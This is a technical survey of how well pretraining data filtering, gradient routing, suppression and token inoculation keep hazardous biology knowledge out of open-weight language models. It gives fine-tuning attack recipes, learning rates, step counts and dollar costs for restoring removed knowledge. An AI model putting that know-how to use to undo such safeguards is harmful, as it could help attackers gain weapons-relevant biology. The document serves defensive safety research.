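O'Brien and colleagues had to fix WMDP's biology test before they could use it to measure what the models had failed to learn. Someone who knows no biology can score 46% on it by always picking the longest answer, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Three large language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer options.

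The researchers dropped the 405 questions that all three models got right in this way, leaving 868. They also made a version that doesn't show the model the options. The evaluator instead measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusts for length, and takes the most probable one. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out those that make no sense without the options, such as those with "both A and C" as an answer.

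The table shows accuracy in per cent on the original benchmark and on the two parts it was split into. The weaker filter uses only keywords for the main pretraining data and adds the classifier for the annealing data.

| Model | All questions | Dropped as guessable | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 |
| Strong filter | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 |
| Weaker filter | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 |

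The strong filter lowered accuracy on the dropped questions by 24 points, nearly three times as much as on the remaining questions. Filtering should hardly have affected the dropped questions if a model could answer them without knowing any biology. The large models had probably recognised, in many cases, which option was a true statement about biology, so the trimmed test may understate the effect of filtering. But the filtered models still got about half of the dropped questions right, so part of the original score comes from guessing.

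Fine-tuning could in principle raise a model's WMDP score from 25% to 46% just by teaching it to prefer long answers, so a score in the forties is weak evidence that the model has recovered any knowledge of biology. That preference could not explain recoveries to 60% and above, such as those Łucki and colleagues produced with a few harmless passages.

### How the filtered models performed

Filtering removed much of the knowledge measured by the repaired tests, with little loss of other abilities. In the next table, general ability is the average score on four tests: MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

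| Filter (main pretraining, then annealing) | Kept questions | Without visible options | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keywords, keywords (strong) | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keywords, keywords and classifier (weaker) | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Keywords and classifier in both | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

The filtered models did no better than chance when the answer options were hidden, but they still scored 9 or 10 points above it when the options were shown, perhaps because some guessable questions remain in the set. To check that the filtered models were not just less used to multiple-choice questions, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and one filtered model on nearly 99,000 documents of such questions. Both models' scores rose by only about two points.

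For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Che and colleagues tested this method under the name representation rerouting. A second version added an adversary that disturbs the activations during training. Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when the prompt did not show the answer options.

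Filtering withstood fine-tuning better than circuit breaking did. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on the WMDP forget set for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, in two runs that changed all the weights and two that used LoRA. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as the circuit-breaking ones. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text instead quickly made circuit breaking ineffective, but the filtered models' scores did not change. Training on Wikipedia can remove an obstacle to knowledge a model still stores, but the text contains little of the knowledge the filtered models lacked.

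Filtering had weaknesses too. Putting sixteen example questions with answers in the prompt raised the scores of filtered models more than those of models with circuit breaking. Disturbing the models' activations did the same, but only when the models could see the answer options, which suggests that they were getting better at guessing. Filtered models with circuit breaking added resisted the attacks best overall.

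They also tried teaching the models false biology by adding rewritten papers full of errors to the annealing data. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised WMDP scores. The false papers may have taught the models enough of the vocabulary to guess better.

### The price of undoing the filter

Running ten thousand steps costs very little, even though most unlearning fails within a few hundred. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of these fine-tuning runs takes about 10 hours on a single H200 chip, or roughly $50. They put the cost of reversing the safeguard at under $100 for someone who has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

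O'Brien and colleagues agree that the computation would not stop anybody who could already run a hundred steps. They expect the data to be harder to obtain. Their attack used the papers from which the WMDP questions were written, and the whole WMDP benchmark cost more than $200,000 to produce. An attacker seeking truly dangerous knowledge would need experts to find and select the text, although nobody has measured how much worse an attack with poorer text would do.

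The estimate of 10,000 steps may also be too high. The published attacks used a single learning rate, $2\times10^{-5}$. Rosati and colleagues tried a range of learning rates, and at $3\times10^{-5}$ a filtered model from the same project passed 60% on WMDP biology after 126 steps. That result isn't directly comparable with the 10,000 steps, because it used the full benchmark, including guessable questions. A fairer test would search for the attacker's best learning rate, as *DETER* (2026) does when it measures how much fine-tuning a model needs to match an unfiltered one.

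### Hazardous text in the prompt

A filtered model can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, designed to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did badly when they saw only the question, but both they and the unfiltered model did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, because it interferes with how a model processes hazardous text wherever the text comes from. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstracts, every defence failed, including filtering combined with circuit breaking.

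How much this matters depends on what the attacker already has. Someone who can put the right passage in the prompt can also read it, so the model may add little. In this test, the abstract contained the answer, and the model only had to read it carefully. A more capable model could do much more with the same material by finding it through a search tool, combining several sources and explaining them to a novice. The test did not cover that kind of help.

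The case for filtering is stronger for open-weight models than for models behind an interface. Filtering does not stop a model from using hazardous text that a user supplies, so a developer who has to guard against this needs other defences anyway. Behind an interface, the provider can monitor requests and block them, which somewhat weakens the case for filtering. The provider could also make use of the model's ability to work from supplied text by giving trusted users a database of the missing material, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest. With open weights, users can switch off any monitoring, but filtering at least obliges an attacker to find the material.

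### Filtering token by token

Removing whole documents discards harmless text when only a few sentences are hazardous, and it misses hazardous sentences in documents that look harmless overall. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the neighbouring knowledge of biology.

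Medical tokens were filtered in two ways. With loss masking, the model still reads a medical token as context for later ones, but isn't trained to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Removal is more thorough but leaves gaps in the text.

Labelling single tokens by hand would take too long, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They had a language model describe the features and kept about 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated at least one. The second rule catches whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", not only the technical word. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these labels,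 since running the autoencoder over an entire pretraining corpus would take too much compute.

To measure the effect, they asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need in order to predict medical text equally badly:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C_{\text{filtered}}}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}(L)}$$

Here $C_{\text{filtered}}$ is the filtered model's training compute, $L$ is its loss on medical text, and $C_{\text{unfiltered}}(L)$ is the training compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for token removal. The second figure is less certain because the models spanned roughly two orders of magnitude in compute, so a factor of 7,000 seems to depend on extending the trend to unfiltered models smaller than any that were trained.

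Models with token filtering also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse in biology, but not noticeably worse in other non-medical subjects. Their answers to ordinary health questions were at least ten times worse for correctness. When Rathi and Radford varied how much text they removed, token filtering reduced performance in biology less than document filtering did for the same loss in medicine.

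The slowdown also grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. As models got larger, the unfiltered ones improved at medicine much faster than the filtered ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse in models larger than those they tested, if such models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter or from a few more in the prompt.

Their fine-tuning results show a smaller advantage for document filtering over unlearning than those of O'Brien and colleagues. For each model, Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate that let an attacker catch up with the unfiltered model fastest. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to catch up as a model unlearned with RMU. Models trained with loss masking needed 3 times as many, and those trained with removal 13 times. In the attacks on *Deep Ignorance*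 models, document filtering had an advantage of more than tenfold, but the comparison was with a different unlearning method, on a narrower subject, and used multiple-choice questions as the measure. The size of filtering's advantage over unlearning clearly depends on such choices.

### Cases where filtering did little

Anthropic tried filtering out documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with modest results. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that the filter lowered a medium-sized model's WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because it removed a third of the model's lead over random guessing. But that lead was under 9 points before filtering, so the experiment could not have shown a large effect.

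OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was more discouraging. OpenAI ran the model's pretraining data through the weapons filters from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

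This is weak evidence against filtering. Most facts appear in more than one document, so removing half of a dataset can leave them in the other half. The comparison concerns the halving, so it doesn't show how well the GPT-4o filter worked. Better evidence from industry is also hard to find. Casper and colleagues note that developers often don't report in their model cards how much data they removed. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI says that AI companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

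Filtering has failed most clearly in biology models that work on sequences instead of text. The training data for Evo 2, a model of DNA, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, fine-tuned the model on most of the species in a viral genus and tested it on one they had held back. Within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on one chip, it predicted the held-back species as well as it predicted harmless DNA. Generalising to a whole held-back genus was much harder. In one of the two viral families tested, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts, fell by only about 20% after 1,000 steps. In the other, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

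They also trained a probe on Evo 2's activations to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Without fine-tuning of Evo 2, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.159 with laboratory measurements, about the same as those of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. The same kind of probe on an ordinary text model, which had never been trained on DNA, reached about 0.10. Much of the probe's success may therefore come from its own training data rather than from anything Evo 2 had retained.

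No version of Evo 2 was trained on unfiltered data, so nobody can tell how much its filter achieved. Maiwald and colleagues made this comparison with protein models, training models of five sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, especially the larger models, and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, this cost between $47 and $79 and used less than 0.5% as many tokens as pretraining.

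### Why the results differ

Filter quality explains some of the differences. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their labels at random and found that even a small rise in errors made filtering much less effective. A more sophisticated classifier doesn't always make a better filter. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified labelled examples best. But when they used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised the model's score on hazardous questions. The labelled examples came from a language model and probably differ from real web pages.

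A crude filter can work well if it removes enough. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* worked about as well as the list and classifier together, despite its many false alarms. Rathi and Radford found that a filter which removes too much can still separate the two subjects, provided the model is large enough to learn the harmless one from what remains. For safety, the text a filter misses therefore matters more than the text it removes by mistake. The halved datasets of gpt-oss look like the worst case.

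Casper and colleagues suggest that the breadth of what is filtered also matters. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science and engineering, but less well for niche topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. The DNA results fit this pattern, since a model can infer a missing species from its relatives more easily than a missing genus. Maiwald and colleagues found a similar pattern when they widened their filter from the proteins of viruses that infect humans to all viral proteins and their close relatives. In the 650-million-parameter model, the wider filter removed 42 times as many entries and had about 1.6 times the effect on viral proteins.

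A filter's breadth does not by itself determine how well it protects, because the wide filter was as easy to reverse as the narrower ones might have been. The attacker needed the missing data, and viral protein sequences are mostly public. Filtering text gives better protection if the text is scarce or takes an expert to recognise. Those conditions depend on the world outside the model and can change after a release.

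O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be toxic or compliant without any particular knowledge, but cannot state a precise fact it has never come across. If they are right, filtering works better against hazardous knowledge than against hazardous behaviour.

The evidence on model size is mixed. In both sets of experiments that varied model size, filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Filtering had hardly any effect on gpt-oss, which is far larger than any of those models, but its filter was so incomplete that size may not be the reason. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less fine-tuning to recover, as a share of their pretraining, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Neither trend justifies a prediction about a model a hundred times larger.

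### What filtering costs

Filtering most damages harmless knowledge close to the hazardous subject. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter mainly damaged knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. In the *Deep Ignorance* models, the average score fell by less than one point even with the strong filter, though O'Brien and colleagues caution that removing so much text may have effects that standard benchmarks miss. Replacing the removed text with safe text on similar subjects reduces the damage, as does filtering by token.

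A model that knows less about a subject may also be worse at recognising when to refuse. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that refusals become more precise the more a model knows about a hazardous subject, and proposes marking hazardous sentences in the training data instead of deleting them. Rathi and Radford's results were more favourable to filtering. After being trained to refuse health questions, their models with token removal refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions, but the model with document filtering refused harmless requests almost as often as medical ones. A model may be able to refuse all questions on a subject just by telling unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones, but the filtered models had more trouble telling one branch of medicine from another. They would probably struggle to answer safe questions about viruses while refusing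 dangerous ones.

Filtering mistakes can take a lot of compute to correct, and a developer finds out whether the filter worked only after a long training run. If the filter removed too much, the developer can continue training on the missing text, which Rathi and Radford expect to be fairly efficient. If it let too much through, the model has already learned the material, and the developer must either pretrain again or fall back on unlearning, with the problems of surviving knowledge that filtering was supposed to avoid. Pretraining again takes another 15,600 chip-hours for a 6.9-billion-parameter model and vastly more for a frontier model.

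The same expense limits how many versions of a model a developer can offer. A company might want one version without hazardous biology for the public and another with it for vetted laboratories. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) points out that each version needs its own pretraining run, so the cost of pretraining with filtered data grows in proportion to the number of versions.

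Some dangerous skills may not be separable from useful ones. An explanation of how a programming error lets an intruder take over a computer is also what a programmer needs to find and fix the error. Labelling individual tokens does not help with such a passage, since the same words teach both attack and defence. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive hacking among the cases where it is still unclear whether filtering can limit the dangerous skill without limiting the useful one.

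## Suppressing or isolating knowledge during pretraining

When a developer filters pretraining data, the model still learns something from the passages the filter misses. Two newer approaches include the rejected text in pretraining. One trains the model to predict that text badly. The other lets the model learn from it, but steers what it learns into a small set of weights that the developer deletes before release.

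### Training against a subject throughout pretraining

Maria Ios Glarou and Martin Jaggi of the Swiss university EPFL tested the first approach in *DETER* (2026). They used medicine as a harmless proxy, as Rathi and Radford had, and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages. A classifier ranked the pages by medical content, and they removed the highest-ranked 20% of the text. On labelled test pages, this cutoff removed 99% of the medical pages, but more than half of the pages it removed were not medical.

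For suppression they used only the most medical quarter of the removed text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model took one step of gradient ascent on this text, which makes the text less probable. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, the two kinds of step are:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta; D_{\text{kept}}) \qquad\qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta; D_{\text{medical}})$$

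Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\ell$ is the prediction loss, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $c$ sets the strength of suppression. Glarou and Jaggi set $c$ to 5 in the smaller models and 3 in the largest. The extra steps add about 2% to the training compute.

They then attacked each model by fine-tuning it on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, until it predicted other PubMed papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For each model they used the learning rate that reached this level fastest. The table gives the number of fine-tuning tokens this took, in millions.

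| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering + RMU | Document filtering + suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521M | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030M | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression made the attack take about 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone, while RMU increased the number by only about half. Suppression barely changed the loss on general text. It made the model worse at biology questions, but less so than RMU and token filtering did.

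The timing of suppression seems to matter more than the training objective. When Glarou and Jaggi applied gradient ascent to a finished 521-million-parameter model, using the same medical documents, the attack took only about 6% more tokens than against filtering alone. When they spread the ascent through pretraining, the attack took 13.5 times as many. They suggest that ordinary training keeps repairing useful predictions between the suppression steps, so the damage stays concentrated on medicine.

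A model's poor performance before an attack can be a misleading measure of durability, as another of their experiments shows. Optimisers track running statistics of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate statistics for ordinary training and suppression. In one comparison at 113 million parameters, sharing a single set raised the loss on PubMed text by 10.99, compared with 0.47 for separate sets, but the attack took almost the same number of tokens in both cases. Sharing also ruined the model's predictions of biology text.

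The filtered model in these experiments is close to a never-trained control, since it saw very little medical text. The suppressed model was much harder to teach than that control, so missing knowledge cannot account for all of its resistance. Suppression must have left something in the weights that hinders learning medicine. An attacker may be able to remove such an obstacle with less effort than it takes to overcome it by fine-tuning, as Łucki and colleagues did when they removed a few directions from RMU's activations. Glarou and Jaggi measured resistance only to fine-tuning, and they leave open whether the suppressed model holds less medical knowledge or organises it differently.

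The budgets are also small in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens amount to about 50 fine-tuning steps, or 0.01% of the tokens the model saw in pretraining.

### Why one filtered model lasted 0.1 million tokens and another 300 million

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, while the largest filtered model in *DETER* needed only about 100,000 to catch up. Both projects filtered documents, but they tested quite different things.

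| | *DETER* | *Deep Ignorance* |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.03 billion parameters | 6.9 billion parameters |
| Filtered subject | Medicine | Biology related to weapons |
| Fine-tuning data | PubMed papers | The papers behind the WMDP questions |
| Measure of recovery | Loss on other PubMed papers | Accuracy on WMDP biology questions |
| End of the attack | When the loss matched an unfiltered model's | After a fixed 305 million tokens |
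| Learning rate | Fastest of several | One |

Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers measured recovery. Before any fine-tuning, the largest filtered model in *DETER* had a loss on PubMed text only 0.21 higher than the unfiltered model's. Two or three fine-tuning steps removed that difference. That is enough training to teach a model the style and common vocabulary of research papers, but hardly any medicine.

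The results on medical questions in *DETER* support this reading. Glarou and Jaggi measured each model's loss on the correct answers, which is higher when the model assigns them a lower probability, for models of up to 521 million parameters. At that size, the filtered model's loss on the answers was 1.37 higher than the unfiltered model's before the attack. Once the attack had brought its loss on PubMed text down to the unfiltered model's level, its loss on the answers was still 1.54 higher.

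Text loss does not always recover this quickly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) also used it to measure recovery, and its filtered models, with only 254 million parameters, needed 85 to 92 million tokens of biology text to match the unfiltered model's loss. That unfiltered model had trained on Wikipedia articles like those in the test, so matching it meant learning much of what it had learned about biology. The unfiltered model in *DETER* had trained on web pages and not specifically on research papers, which probably made its PubMed loss easier to match.

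The other differences explain less of the gap or should have reduced it. In *DETER*, larger filtered models needed slightly fewer tokens than smaller ones, so size alone is unlikely to account for a factor of 3,000. The attackers in *Deep Ignorance* had the papers the questions came from, which should have sped up recovery. They also used a single learning rate, which probably slowed it, since Rosati and colleagues needed far fewer steps at a slightly higher rate.

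The 300 million figure is more relevant to a safety case, because an attacker wants correct answers about a hazardous subject rather than a model that predicts papers well on average. But a better-tuned attack would probably need far less, so a developer should combine the two designs by measuring accuracy on specific questions and searching for the attacker's best settings.

The 0.10 million figure is still useful for comparing defences under the same attack, but the ranking can change with the measure. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their two largest suppressed models, to 8 and 16 million tokens, those models remained worse at medical questions than models with document filtering, but by the end they had lost their advantage over models with token filtering.

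### Steering knowledge into removable weights

Suppression acts on weights that the model also uses for everything else. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, try to keep the target knowledge out of those weights in the first place. During training, an algorithm works backwards from the model's error to calculate a gradient, which determines how each weight should change. Gradient routing multiplies this signal by a mask on its way back:

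$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $v$ is an intermediate result in the network, and the sum covers every result $u$ that the network computes directly from $v$. The tildes mark gradients that the masks have altered. Setting every $\alpha$ to 1 gives ordinary training, while setting an $\alpha$ to 0 stops any learning signal from passing back along that connection. The developer chooses the masks separately for each piece of text, so the whole network can process a hazardous passage while only a chosen part learns from it.

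To remove a subject, Cloud and colleagues add neurons to some layers, route learning from the forget set to them, and delete them after pretraining. A little training on the retain set then repairs the damage. They tried this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, where the forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. They also applied it to a 700-million-parameter model.

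Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In their Wikipedia experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. Training then depended on the label of the text:

- *Biology:* the whole network processes the text, but only the reserved weights change.
- *Not biology:* the reserved weights are set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
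- *Unlabelled:* all the weights take part and change as usual.

After training, they deleted the reserved weights. If the method worked perfectly, the remaining weights would hold no spare copies of the target knowledge, as with perfect filtering.

*Gradient Routing* masked signals in only a few layers, so some of what the model learned from the forget set reached weights that stayed in the model. The masking also disrupted the rest of training. When Shilov and colleagues ran that version on Wikipedia, the finished model was about as good as a model trained on filtered data was after only 20% of its training.

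### Hazardous text that nobody labelled

Filtering would be simpler than routing if a developer could label every hazardous passage, so the case for routing rests on the passages that labels miss. Once labelled text has made the reserved weights good at a subject, unlabelled text on that subject also tends to use and change those weights. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. When they routed learning about only the word "California" to one dimension of a model's activations, that dimension also came to represent "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

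Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge still leaks into the rest of the network. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked, whereas a model with ordinary filtering learns from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, but that is a narrow range from which to predict how a large model would behave.

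Wikipedia was a more realistic test because its articles on medicine or chemistry may also contain information about biology. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The researchers converted each model's loss into the training compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The table shows the resulting percentage reduction in effective compute. A high number is good for biology and bad for the other subjects.

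| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than the strict filter and did less harm to performance on related subjects, but it was the only method that made the model worse at general subjects. The filtered models improved on general subjects because they were trained on other material in place of the biology.

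These differences look modest for such a complicated method, and the weak filter already did well. The argument for masking is stronger when the labels are poor. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* tested a related method called GRAM, which gives each sensitive subject its own removable module. With labels on only half the training data, a GRAM model with its modules removed predicted the sensitive text about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, compared with 85% for filtering. Much of a model's ability to predict scientific text comes from general knowledge of language, which no method here tries to remove, so 60% is a better result than it may seem.

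The same project included models with up to 5 billion parameters, and when the labels were complete, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. One GRAM training run can also produce both public and restricted versions of a model, because the developer can choose which modules to keep in each version.

### Relearning after the weights are gone

Deleting the reserved weights made biology knowledge about as hard to recover as filtering did. Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their Wikipedia models on equal amounts of biology and other text until each model predicted biology text as well as the unfiltered model did. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million biology tokens. The masked model needed 92 million, the same as the strictly filtered model, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million.

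A model that is worse in general might also take longer to recover. To check this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack using filtered models whose training they had stopped early, so that all the models started with the same loss on general text. The masked model then took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one. The masked model's loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

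This is good evidence that routing can be as durable as filtering, but only for small models and only as measured by text loss. The models were too small to give meaningful results on WMDP. The fine-tuning test for GRAM is weaker evidence of how it would hold up against a determined attacker, because it used only about 0.5 million tokens per subject. Shilov and colleagues expect their models, like filtered models, to be able to use hazardous information supplied in a prompt.

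Both methods need a new pretraining run. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* tries to avoid this by moving knowledge in an already trained model into new "experts", parts of a network that process only some tokens, and then deleting them. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 42.8% on WMDP biology, compared with 78.3% for a model unlearned with RMU. However, the procedure restores the deleted experts for that fine-tuning and deletes them again afterwards. The result therefore applies to a developer who is still preparing a model, and is little evidence of how the method would withstand an attacker who has only the released weights.

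### Keeping the knowledge behind a special token

*Mark, Don't Erase*, from a team at the South Korean company NAVER, uses a method called token inoculation. It keeps the hazardous knowledge but ties its use to a special token that ordinary users cannot insert in the right place.

The researchers continued pretraining finished chat models on biology papers, inserting the token before each sentence that scored above a hazard threshold. They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 hazardous questions with the token placed just before the correct answer. For 500 of the same questions, they also trained the models to refuse when the token was absent. In normal use the provider never supplies the token, so the model should refuse.

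On Qwen2.5-14B, this lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because refusals counted as wrong. Average accuracy on the tested MMLU subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training the model only to refuse cut WMDP accuracy to 1.9% but also cut the MMLU average to 47.9%, because the model refused many harmless questions.

The method was less precise when the model had to write its own answers. The model refused 88% of the hazardous questions but also 30% of those from the virology part of MMLU. Training only to refuse raised the refusal rate on the virology questions to 48%. The model with RMU almost never refused and usually answered the hazardous questions wrongly, but 13.8% of its answers still contained details that at least one of three AI judges rated usable, compared with 6.9% for token inoculation. A multiple-choice score would miss that a wrong answer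 can still be unsafe.

The researchers tested their argument that knowledge makes refusals more precise by varying how many of the answers in the fine-tuning data were correct. Models that kept more hazardous knowledge tended to distinguish better between hazardous and harmless questions. The correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 runs), but it suggests that removing the knowledge makes refusals less precise.

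That drawback may be worth avoiding in a hosted model. The provider controls the text just before the model's answer, so users cannot put the token there. When the researchers typed the token into the question instead, the model refused slightly more often.

This protection disappears with open weights, because anyone who runs the model controls the whole input, including the place reserved for the token, and can also fine-tune the model. Token inoculation closely resembles the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. *Mark, Don't Erase* excludes attackers who hold the weights and states that an open release would need other defences. Token inoculation could support a safety case based on the provider's control of a hosted model, but not an inability argument, because it teaches the model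 the hazardous answers.

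## Judging a safety case for an open-weight release

An inability argument fails if any of its premises fails. A developer who used unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from a model will have trouble with different premises than one who filtered that knowledge out of the training data, so they can defend different claims once the weights are public.

### Six premises and two models

Clymer and colleagues set out the standard structure of an inability argument. In slightly shortened form, the developer has to establish that:

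1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, has worked out how someone could use the unrestricted model to cause the harm.
2. A model that fails the chosen proxy tasks could not carry out those plans.
3. The model fails the tasks even after the developer fine-tunes it to pass them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will keep failing as people modify it during the deployment window, the period that the safety case covers.
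6. The red team is about as good as real attackers at finding plans.

Two hypothetical open-weight models have about 7 billion parameters each, and both score close to chance on WMDP biology. One developer used RMU, and the other filtered the pretraining data as in *Deep Ignorance*. The table lists the verdict on each premise.

| Premise | Unlearned with RMU | Trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|
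| Red team has found the plans | Depends on the red team | Depends on the red team |
| Proxy tasks are well chosen | Doubtful if they test only recall | Doubtful if they test only recall |
| Model fails after fine-tuning | False | Holds if the training data do not teach the answers |
| Fine-tuning brings out ability | Holds, since it did so here | Probably holds, since the model has no defence against training |
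| Model fails after later modification | False | False if the attacker has the right text |
| Red team matches real attackers | Hard to defend for future years | Hard to defend for future years |

The argument for the RMU model fails as soon as somebody fine-tunes it. Łucki and colleagues restored most of an RMU model's biology score by fine-tuning it on ten passages from its retain set. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a version of Zephyr-7B whose score RMU had lowered from 64.3% to 30.4%. After 200 steps of eight passages each, the score returned to about its original level, even when the passages came from Wikipedia, which could hardly have taught the model hazardous biology.

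The filtered model holds up much better against this kind of test. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, neither practice at multiple-choice questions nor training on Wikipedia text raised its score by much. These results are informative because the filtered model, unlike one with a defence such as TAR, learns normally.

However, the filtered model does not satisfy the premise about later modification, because fine-tuning on the right biology papers teaches it what the filter removed. This is new learning rather than recovery, but the modified model can still cause the harm.

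The proxy tasks are also a problem because WMDP tests recall, but an attacker can connect the model to a search engine or put a paper in the prompt. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use information supplied in the prompt. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at searching the web for answers in their field, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be a poor research assistant for an attacker even with full internet access. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this directly in large models. A developer could do so by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tools and long task.

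Developers will also struggle to show that their red team matches real attackers. Clymer and colleagues expect red teams to miss the best scaffolding, the software that people build around a model to let it use tools or work in steps. They suggest that a developer could either argue that scaffolding will improve only a little, or track its progress and reassess the model when it improves. After an open release, the developer can still reassess the model but cannot withdraw it.

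Each developer can still defend a narrower claim. The developer of the RMU model can claim that someone who downloads the original copy and asks it ordinary questions will get little help with hazardous biology, but this is little reassurance once somebody posts a restored copy. The developer of the filtered model can claim that an attacker with no specialist text cannot get the missing knowledge out of the weights. This claim is much more useful, but it depends on how much the filter missed and how hard the text is to find.

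### Whether money, data or skill stops an attacker

A developer who says that a model resists 10,000 steps of fine-tuning has to explain what that would cost an attacker. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such an attack on a filtered model would take ten hours on one H200 chip and cost about $50, or about $5 per hour. At that price, an attack that needed 34 chip-hours would cost only $170. An attacker who did not know the best settings could try five learning rates with three random seeds each, as Rosati and colleagues did. Those 15 runs would cost $750 at ten chip-hours each, or $2,550 at 34.

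Larger models cost more to attack. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. An attacker would need about 40 H200 chips just to hold them, and those would cost roughly $200 an hour. Training every weight with a standard optimiser can take about eight times as much memory, which would raise the price to around $1,600 an hour. LoRA would need far less memory than full training. These prices would deter a hobbyist but not a criminal group or a state.

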